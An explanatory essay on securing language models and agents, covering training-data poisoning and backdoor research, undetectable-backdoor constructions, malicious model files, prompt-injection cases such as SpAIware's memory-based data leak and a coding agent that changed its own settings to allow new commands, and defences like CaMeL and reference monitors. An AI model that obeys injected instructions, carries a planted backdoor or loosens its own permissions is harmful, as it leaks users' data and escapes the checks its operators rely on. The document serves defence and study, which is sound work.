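Earlier studies of language models assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. That would make large models safer, because they train on more text. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to supply 260 million.

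In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per weight. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, got half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

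The researchers wanted a model that writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. This is about as harmless as a backdoor can be, and they chose it because they could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50.

The increase was above 200 for every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

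In their other experiments too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, planted during fine-tuning, made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected that backdoor's success.

The figure of 250 is for one very simple behaviour, and not every poison follows the same rule. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes one that can make a model fond of Catholicism whenever a prompt mentions Ronald Reagan. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, so doubling the number of poisoned examples without changing their share did not strengthen the effect. However, the result would look the same if both datasets had already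 reached the greatest possible effect. The researchers could not produce the reverse, a fondness for Reagan in discussions of Catholicism, which suggests that some backdoors are much harder to plant than others.

### Does a backdoor survive the rest of training?

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted while a model learns to predict text survives the later training that turns the model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

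A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, poisoned up to 0.1% of that text, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was ordinary text that would turn up by itself on the computers of a particular organisation. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the better of two poison designs gave these results:

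| Size of model | Success with the ordinary trigger | Success with the rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Each prompt was tried 32 times and counted as a success if at least one attempt produced the command. A success rate of about 8% per attempt would give 92.7%, so the table makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. But an agent may encounter an ordinary trigger many times a day, so even a low success rate could matter.

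Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on tests of general ability, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, so a bank that ran such tests would find nothing wrong.

Poisoning 0.1% of this text takes 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. The attack on the largest model tested still worked occasionally at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the number in those documents, although the results at low rates come from single training runs. The attack succeeded more often with each increase in model size, but 4 billion weights is small by current standards, so the trend is weak evidence about today's largest models.

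Of the two poison designs, documents that stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose mostly worked better than imitation conversations between a user and an assistant. A filter that removes chat transcripts from web text would therefore miss the more effective kind.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that stopped working after further training on clean pairs of better and worse answers. The backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, made models comply with requests they should refuse. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, or 90 out of 4,500, was enough for a success rate above 90% before the further training. Hu and colleagues used pairs from the same public collection, but their backdoor's success rate only fell from 92.0% to 91.3%.

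The subject of the training data may explain the difference. The pairs taught models to avoid harmful answers, the behaviour the first backdoor undermined, while the second backdoor concerned computer commands. If this is right, clean training removes a backdoor when it happens to cover the same behaviour, so a bank that doesn't know what the attacker planted can't choose the right examples.

### Getting poison into web data

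In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined how an outsider could tamper with training data. Several large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images later. If a listed domain expires in the meantime, an attacker can buy it and serve different images. The researchers calculated that $60 would have been enough in 2022 to control 0.01% of either of two well-known datasets.

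Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers usually train on periodic snapshots of it. A malicious edit made shortly before a snapshot ends up in the dataset even if a volunteer removes it from the site within the hour. Carlini's group, as cited by Souly and colleagues, estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that the 250 documents had in the largest model's training text. The estimate is an upper limit, and edits on that scale would surely attract attention, but an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents can attract much less.

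Developers also discard a lot of web text because it is duplicated or badly written, so an attacker has to publish more documents than the attack needs. Developers can screen the remaining text for harmful content, but Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that a model given enough attempts could write training data that passed such a screen and still made another model misbehave.

### When clean data strengthens a poison

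A bank might test a purchased dataset by fine-tuning a spare copy of its model on it and looking for odd behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* how a poisoned dataset can pass that test and still cause harm later.

Researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, which contained no words, for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these poisoned lists, and it never answered in German. Next they mixed the 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

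Lists of numbers can pass on a habit only between models that start from the same weights, an effect called subliminal learning. The strengthening doesn't depend on this effect, however. In another experiment, the researchers added a white patch to handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. At first, a small image classifier also read patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s 9.8% of the time. The rate rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the kind of clean data matters more than the amount.

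Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the number task with the name, so nothing in them shows which one goes with German. The model links the German habit to the task because the task is the larger part of the input. Ordinary questions don't involve lists of numbers, so the habit never shows. The clean lists contain the task without the habit, so the model can link the habit only to the name.

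Clarke and colleagues put this into a small formula for the share of the habit that appears when someone mentions the name:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists connecting the habit with the task and with the name. The name is a small part of the input, so c is much larger than a. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned lists alone give

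L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 3%

and adding 100,000 clean lists of the same kind gives

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 76%

If the clean examples are on an unrelated subject, q is zero and L stays at 3%. The formula has the right general shape, but it doesn't predict that a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes works with no clean data.

The language models in these experiments had at most about 8 billion weights, and the researchers poisoned only their fine-tuning. The effect was also weaker for harmful behaviour. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating at a task under an instruction that invited cheating. Adding clean examples under a normal instruction raised the rate of broader misbehaviour from 6.7% to 15.7% when the inviting instruction was present.

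Even so, the bank should test a purchased dataset in the mixture it plans to train on. It could also remove names, templates and other marks that distinguish one supplier's examples from another's. Clarke and colleagues suggest this but have not tried it.

### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

A supplier who trains a model has far more control over a backdoor than an outsider who poisons the data and has to hope that training produces the intended one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company then sells applicants advice on which digits of their application to change so that the bank approves it.

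The paper defines such a backdoor precisely. The dishonest trainer produces a classifier h̃, whose answers are +1 or −1, and a secret key. For any input x, someone with the key can quickly compute a similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from an honestly trained classifier noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A detector with unlimited time could still succeed.

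The first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign messages, which can be any text or data, but anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. The trainer adds a signature checker alongside the normal classifier. The checker treats most of the loan application as the message and a few insignificant digits as the signature, and it reverses the decision if the signature is valid. An undoctored application will practically never contain a valid signature, so the bank could run tests for years without triggering the backdoor. Seeing other people's doctored applications wouldn't help anyone without the secret key produce a new one.

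This works for every kind of classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The weakness is that an expert who examined the network's weights might recognise the checker, but even then they could not find an input that activates it.

The second construction withstands a full inspection, but only in a particular kind of network. It has a single hidden layer and accepts an application if this total is above zero:

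Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and then fits only the weights wᵢ to the data. A dishonest trainer does all of this correctly, on the real data, but rigs the random numbers so that adding the secret key to x moves every cosine by about half a cycle. Because

cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

every term changes sign, and a total of −0.8 becomes about +0.8. The bank can examine the data, the weights and the random numbers without learning whether anyone rigged them. To find out, it would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which other researchers had proved to be at least as hard as certain problems about lattices. In one respect this backdoor is weaker than the first, since anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract the two and obtain the key.

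The second proof doesn't cover language models, because training adjusts all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They also expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data alone would probably be detectable, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces. So the theorem rules out a test that could clear any model from any untrusted supplier, but it doesn't show that the attacks by Hu's or Souly's group are undetectable.

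The paper also suggests defences that don't depend on detecting the tampering. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the company used them, but producing the proof would take the company considerably more computing than the training. The bank could also apply randomised smoothing to each application, but that helps only if the bank knows roughly how much a doctored application has been changed.

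### Did the lattice results of November 2026 affect the proof?

A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of stacked boxes but usually in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the shortest step between two of its points is very hard when the grid is poorly described, and cryptographers have built encryption on that difficulty. Some systems use unstructured lattices, while others use structured ones, whose extra algebraic pattern makes encryption faster.

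In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored the pattern and treated structured lattices as no easier than other lattices. For one family of structured lattices, the new algorithm's running time grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured block. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected, but the advantage appears only when n is extremely large. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the current American encryption standards.

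The backdoor proof assumes that problems on arbitrary lattices, which have no special pattern, are hard. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream unstructured systems, with or without a quantum computer, and that some of its other results strengthen the case for using these systems. The November results therefore leave the proof intact. They would matter to a dishonest trainer who had used structured lattices to make the backdoor more efficient.

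*A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) presents a method that would also solve various problems on general lattices. If the method worked, it would affect the proof, because someone with a large quantum computer could in principle recognise the rigged random numbers. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have since published a theorem that appears to rule the method out, and Simon posted a revised version in October. Even if the method worked, the signature-based backdoor would survive, because the trainer can choose a signature scheme that doesn't use lattices. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a construction for another simple kind of network, which relies on a statistical problem unrelated to lattices.

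### Malicious code in a model file

A downloaded model can also contain ordinary malware. Developers have long saved models as pickle files, a Python file format that can hold instructions as well as numbers. A program that loads such a file may run those instructions with whatever access the program has. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes attackers who upload infected files to public repositories, where developers download them to save time. The malicious code can steal passwords or other data before the model is used, and it runs regardless of the model's weights.

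As with SQL injection, the computer executes something it should only have stored, and a similar fix is available. The safetensors format holds only the weights and a description of their layout, so loading a file doesn't run any code from it, though a bug in the loading program could still let an attacker in, as with any file format. But in 2025, Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face, the best-known public repository, still used pickle.

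Scanners that search pickle files for dangerous instructions are less dependable. The security company ReversingLabs reported in February 2025 that two malicious models on Hugging Face had got past the site's scanner because it handled damaged files differently from the program that loads them. Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman had found the same kind of mismatch between programs that read website certificates.

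Kellas and colleagues also found that existing scanners missed known malicious models. Their tool, PickleBall, works out what each type of model legitimately needs to do while loading and blocks everything else. It rejected all the malicious files in their collection but loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones.

None of this detects a backdoor in the weights, because backdoored weights are still valid numbers in any format. Running the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little access to anything else, limits what hidden code can do. Sandboxing helps less against a backdoored agent, because the bank has to give the agent some access so it can do its job.

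### Signatures and records of origin

An honest publisher can protect a model with a digital signature. The publisher computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs it. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and check it against the signature. As long as the publisher's signing key stays secret, this check exposes any later alteration, even to a single digit of one weight. Tests of the model's behaviour are much less reliable for detecting alterations. But the signature can't reveal tampering that happened before signing. If the publisher unknowingly trained the model on 250 poisoned documents, the signature would still be valid.

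The bank also has to check who signed. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security altered an open language model so that it named the wrong person as the first man on the Moon, while its other answers stayed almost the same. The company uploaded the model under an account name one letter different from the real developer's. A signature from the imitation account would have passed the mathematical check.

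A provenance record for data lists each item's source, collection date and hash. If the dataset is a list of web addresses, checking the hashes can reveal that a lapsed website now serves a different picture. The check also rejects pictures that an honest site has resized, so the usable dataset shrinks over time. It can't detect that a Wikipedia article was already false when it was collected. After an attack, staff can use the record to find which examples came from a dishonest supplier and which models were trained on them, then decide whether to pay for retraining.

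Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, assign provenance records and scans for poison to the data collection stage, and signed files and reproducible builds to the packaging stage. In a reproducible build, an outsider repeats the publisher's work and checks that the same file comes out. A matching file would be much better evidence than a signature, since it would show that the weights came from the stated data. For a large model, this check means paying for the training twice, and differences in how machines round numbers can change the weights even if everyone is honest.

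### How well do backdoor detectors work?

Testers who don't know the trigger can't try every possibility. A trigger of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10¹² combinations, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take about 32 years. Detectors therefore look for indirect signs.

Some defenders examine the training data by running each example through the model and removing those that produce internal states most unlike those of other examples with the same label. This works because examples that share a trigger tend to stand out as a group. These differences are the statistical traces that Goldwasser and colleagues meant. The method suits the road signs better than web text, which has no labels and contains many kinds of oddities.

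Others examine the finished model. In 2024, Anthropic planted backdoors in its own language models and found that a linear classifier could predict from their internal states when they were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers knew what behaviour they were looking for, so an attacker's backdoor might well be harder to catch. The results in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* also suggest this, since even strong defences had little effect on the Reagan backdoor.

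## What changes when a model can use tools and keep memories?

If the bank's assistant can only draft replies, a successful prompt injection produces a bad draft, which an employee can delete. Once the assistant can look up accounts, pay refunds and send emails on its own, the same injection can move money or data before anyone notices. A backdoor in the model's weights becomes more dangerous for the same reason.

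Under the 2007 definition of an attack surface, every tool that sends or changes something is an exit point. Tools that fetch things add entry points, because their results go back into the prompt. The number of routes from entry points to exit points grows quickly. If the bank's assistant can read from five places (emails, attachments, account records, past complaints and the web) and write to four (email, payments, the complaints database and web requests), data from any of the five can end up in any of the four. That makes 20 routes, and the bank probably meant to allow only a few of them.

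Many assistants with memory store notes about a user and add them to the prompt in later conversations. If an outsider can influence what goes into the notes, the notes are untrusted data. An injection normally ends with the conversation, but one saved to memory can return in every later conversation until the user finds and deletes it.

### SpAIware

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed on ChatGPT's app for Mac computers what tools and memory can do together. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on Rehberger's blog, describes this flow of data:

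1. A user asks ChatGPT to look at a web page or document that an attacker has written.
2. The text enters the prompt, and the model treats part of it as an instruction to save a memory.
3. The memory tool stores the attacker's text. The app then adds it to the prompt of every new conversation.
4. In those conversations, the model follows the stored text and writes what the user has typed, and its own replies, into the web address of an image on the attacker's server.
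5. The app contacts that server to fetch the image, and the request carries the data with it. The image can be invisible.

After the user opens one web page, the leak continues for as long as the memory exists.

Rehberger had reported the image route to OpenAI in April 2023. That December, OpenAI added a check on web addresses, but the check ran in the app on the user's device, and at first only the web version had it. The later Mac and Android apps launched without it. When Rehberger reported in May 2024 that a website could plant false memories, OpenAI closed the report as a matter of model safety, not security. He demonstrated the whole chain in June, and OpenAI released a fix in September.

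The fix stopped data from leaking through images, but a website could still plant memories, a step that depends on how the model interprets text. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the security company later got ChatGPT to store instructions from a shared file and carry them out before answering any question. Tenable's *HackedGPT* lists seven flaws and attack techniques, including persistence and leaks from users' memories.

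Even without long-term memory, an attacker's text can affect more than the program it came through. Since late 2025, outside companies have been able to offer apps inside ChatGPT, and all the apps in a conversation share its context. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) showed in *Confused ChatGPT* that one app could write hidden text into that context and so change how the model used another. In their example, a user asks a legitimate hotel app for rooms in Tokyo, and the model searches in Osaka instead. The model is a confused deputy because it uses its access to the hotel app on behalf of a different app. The attack worked on six ChatGPT models, and OpenAI had not blocked it when Wang and colleagues published. They consider the shared context itself the flaw, but it also lets a user plan a trip with several apps at once.

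### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere, argues that designers should treat the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted program. The model may request any action, but a separate piece of software, the reference monitor, checks each request against a written policy and allows or refuses it. The monitor, the policy and the operating system beneath them belong to the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure.

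Under this approach, an attacker who gets the model to request a forbidden refund gains nothing if the monitor refuses it. It doesn't matter whether the request came from an injection, a mistake or a backdoor, which helps a bank that can't tell whether its model has a backdoor. The paper's main reason for not relying on the model is that attackers have repeatedly got past defences built into image classifiers and language models.

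One email can illustrate three of the paper's principles. Mrs Jones writes to the bank's assistant that someone has stolen her card and spent £60, and asks for the money back.

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its job requires. To deal with this email, the assistant needs to read Mrs Jones's account and propose a refund to it. It doesn't need to open other customers' accounts or pay money into a new account. If a thief has hidden an instruction in the email to collect other customers' records, the model may try to follow it, but the database will deny access.

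Complete mediation means that the monitor checks every request, whatever route it takes. The bank might check the recipient of every email but forget that a reply can contain a remote image, which the recipient's mail program will fetch from a server the attacker chooses. Exceptions to the checks cause similar problems. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it exempted one used to test network connections. An injected instruction could use that command to leak secret keys.

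Those two principles determine whether the assistant may read an account and whether it may send an email, but not whether it may include a particular account's details in a particular email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected prompt can still leak data in a plausible message if an isolated assistant is allowed to send mail at all.

Information flow control deals with this by labelling data. The labels record where each item came from and who may read it, and they pass to anything computed from it. If z is computed from x and y, then

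sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Only people who may read both Mrs Jones's email and her account may receive a draft based on them. If the assistant also consults Mr Patel's complaint, no customer may read the result, so the monitor won't send it to Mrs Jones or Mr Patel.

That is the right outcome for one draft, but it becomes a nuisance when the assistant works all morning in one conversation. A language model mixes everything in its prompt, so the cautious rule is to give every output every label in the prompt. After reading 50 emails from 50 customers, the assistant could no longer write to any of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and treats it as an open research problem. The bank can reduce it by starting a fresh prompt for each customer.

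### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

The paper adds two more principles. The trusted parts must resist tampering, and designers must expect people to make mistakes, such as approving something they don't understand. It then applies all five to eleven attacks on real products:

| Attack | What happened | Principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory (SpAIware) | A planted memory leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance, information flow |
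| Claude Code | Text in a code file led the agent to leak secret keys | Least privilege, information flow |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message led the assistant to hide private emails in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led the chatbot to produce a script that stole the user's login | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output contained control codes that a command window executed | Complete mediation, information flow |
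| AI ClickFix | A web page talked a computer-operating agent into running a hostile command | Least privilege, information flow, human error |
| Cursor | A support ticket led a code editor to leak secrets | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin, exposed files | A web page led a coding agent to publish its files on the internet | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin, leaked secrets | A web page led the same agent to send out passwords and keys | Least privilege, information flow |
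| ChatGPT Operator | A posted bug report led the agent to copy personal details from a logged-in site | Information flow, human error |
| Amp | A coding agent changed its own settings to allow new commands | Tamper resistance, information flow |

The table follows the paper's summary, but the paper's longer descriptions disagree with that summary in three cases, so matching an attack to a principle seems to take some judgement. The descriptions add least privilege for SpAIware, add complete mediation and tamper resistance for Cursor, and leave out human error for Operator. Rehberger's account suggests that SpAIware broke complete mediation too, because some apps never ran the existing check on web addresses.

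All eleven attacks broke information flow control. This is not very surprising, because most of them were leaks, and a leak is almost by definition a failure of information flow. The sample is also narrow, since ten of the eleven come from Embrace The Red, which is listed among the paper's affiliations, and they are researchers' demonstrations, not crimes with known victims. They show that the same few design mistakes recur in products from many companies, but not how often criminals exploit them.

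### CaMeL, step by step

The best-known attempt to build such a system is CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It develops the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models. A privileged model chooses the actions without ever seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

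Suppose an employee tells the bank's assistant to send Mrs Jones the statement she asks for in her latest email, at the address she gives there. CaMeL would proceed like this:

1. The privileged model sees the employee's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python:

```
email = latest_email(customer="Jones")
month = quarantined_model("Which month does she want?", email)
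address = quarantined_model("Where should it go?", email)
statement = get_statement(customer="Jones", month=month)
send_email(to=address, attachment=statement)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a month and an address. The interpreter stores both and tags them. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the tags, called capabilities, record each value's sources and its permitted readers.
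4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small piece of code that answers "allow" or "deny". Here the policy asks whether this address may receive this statement. If the address is the one on Mrs Jones's record, the email goes out. If not, the interpreter refuses or asks the employee.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a sixth line to the program, because the program was finished before anything read the email. But the instruction might still get the quarantined model to return the thief's address instead of Mrs Jones's. Willison's original design didn't prevent this, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In CaMeL, the address keeps its tag, so the policy catches it.

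*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a property of this kind for a small programming language with labels. An attacker who changes the untrusted data can't change any value that passes the test for being trusted. A parameterised query gives the same guarantee for the structure of a database command, but training has never produced it for a language model. The guarantee doesn't cover the untrusted values themselves. A hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model return the wrong month, and Mrs Jones would receive a statement she hadn't asked for.

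### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines injections with 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel software. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in one full run but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. The paper presents a rival system, which completed 59, and its researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their set-up, so CaMeL may be able to perform better than these results suggest.

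*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) is less likely to understate CaMeL's performance, since one of its authors, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL. It tested CaMeL with five models on 112 professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss therefore seems to shrink as models get better at planning, but even for these two it is more than one task in eight. An earlier survey, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), had described CaMeL's task performance as "comparable" to that of an unprotected agent, which now looks too favorable.

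Many tasks fail because the privileged model has to write its program before seeing what the tools return. An ordinary agent can read a tool's output and work out what to do with it, but CaMeL has to know the format in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues first had to add a full description of every tool's output. The extra model calls also cost money. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on AgentDojo with an older model, GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for a typical task.

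The guarantee is also limited to a single agent. Suppose the bank has one agent that reads complaints, another that sends emails and a third that directs them, each protected by CaMeL. The directing agent asks the first for a summary and includes it in a message to the email agent. The email agent treats everything from the directing agent as a trusted request, so its privileged model reads text that an outsider wrote. Peters-Gill and colleagues got a system of this kind to send job applicants' details to an outside address.

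On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, averaged over the five models, and 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately. All the remaining successful attacks crossed a boundary between agents in this way. The researchers then made agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter blocked tool results from entering the instruction channel. None of the attacks worked after that, and the change lowered performance on the professional tasks by only another 3.2 points.

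### Six patterns for restricted agents

CaMeL tries to protect an assistant that can do almost anything. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that anyone can make such an assistant reliably safe with current language models, and recommend building more limited ones. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to achieve this, which the bank could use as follows:

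| Pattern | In the bank's assistant | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one action from a fixed list and never sees the result | Get it to pick the wrong item |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it opens the email | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of a letter |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and answers only yes or no | Get the attacker's own email wrongly sorted |
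| Dual model | Willison's design of 2023 | Supply a false address or name |
| Code then execute | CaMeL's program, written in advance | Alter the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the customer's words before the model writes the reply | Influence the step before the deletion |

The table shows how each pattern trades capability for security. An action selector is practically immune to injected instructions in the material it handles, but it can do little more than the menu on the old complaint form. Plan-then-execute can do more, but it leaves an attacker more options. For screening CVs, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest map-reduce or the dual model. If a model reads each CV separately, a candidate who hides an instruction in their CV can improve their own verdict but can't affect anyone else's.

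### Bringing back a language that code can check

Sassaman and colleagues advised keeping a program's input language as simple as the job allows. An assistant that accepts emails can't follow that advice for its own input, but the bank can still apply it to the programs behind the assistant.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the quarantined model can pass information to the privileged one only as numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. In one example, a shopping agent must consider product reviews, any of which might contain an injection. The quarantined model turns each review into two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how favourable it is and one for how relevant, so an instruction hidden in a review can't reach the privileged model.

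For the bank, a report might consist of one of 12 complaint types, a whole number of pounds from 0 to 100, and a yes or no for whether the card is stolen. That allows 12 × 101 × 2 = 2,424 reports, compared with about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible full-length remarks on the form. Any finite language is regular, so the simplest kind of recogniser can check it completely. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists because an attacker could otherwise spell out a message in numbers.

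*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to conversations with other companies' agents, such as a travel agent's chatbot. A language model converts each incoming message into fields like room type and price per night. Ordinary code then checks each field against a list of permitted values or a required type, and deletes anything that doesn't match. Hotel names can't come from a fixed list, so the software replaces them with labels such as "hotel_3". Even if an attacker manipulates the converting model, its output still has to pass the check.

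The researchers tested this filter together with a second one, which makes the user's personal data less specific, in travel, insurance and property. Across the three, the success rate of attempts to manipulate GPT-5 fell from 60.4% to 3.4%, and the success rate of attempts to extract private information fell from 84.7% to 10.2%. The assistant planned trips about as well as before, and sometimes better, perhaps because it no longer had to read sales talk.

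The method needs a subject narrow enough for a fixed vocabulary to cover. Abdelnabi and colleagues used between 112 and 217 fields per subject, which a language model had compiled from examples of honest conversations. They say the method can't work for something like a search assistant, whose job is to read text. It would suit the bank's routine complaints, but the fields would have no room for a customer's unusual problem.

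### Where outside safeguards run into trouble

A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's job may change with each instruction, and the permissions it needs change with it. People also state rules in words like "do not share sensitive data", but a monitor needs a policy that specifies which records are sensitive and which tool calls count as sharing. Developers can use a language model to translate the rules into such a policy, but the translation may be wrong, and the monitor would still enforce it.

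Some tasks also require an agent to change its plan as it goes. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do, which favours defences that fix the plan at the start. Its own 60 tasks all require replanning and contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's notice to log in before paying. A customer who writes "please use my new address from Monday" is giving the bank's assistant the same sort of instruction. Agents using CaMeL or other defences tied to an initial plan failed a large share of the 60 tasks. Filters that remove anything resembling an instruction did even worse, and two of them brought task success close to zero.

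When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, the system usually asks a person. But an employee who approves 200 harmless requests a day will probably approve the harmful one too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded staff may approve unsafe actions, and Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a fraudulent email when jet-lagged. Other users turn off approval requests. The Cursor attack worked only if the developer had disabled approval for the tool concerned or for the whole editor. Approval is therefore most useful when requests are rare, and some recent systems plan their actions so that they need fewer approvals.

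Finally, false information can mislead an agent even if it obeys no injected instructions. Suppose the plan is to freeze Mrs Jones's card if the email reports a theft, and otherwise to send a standard reply. Anyone who can send a convincing email in her name can then freeze her card. The email only selects one of the plan's branches, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering and don't count as a breach. Jacob and colleagues also exclude misleading data from the attacks they defend against. A shopping agent that reduces reviews to numbers is immune to injected commands, but a seller can still mislead it by buying fifty reviews that score 10.

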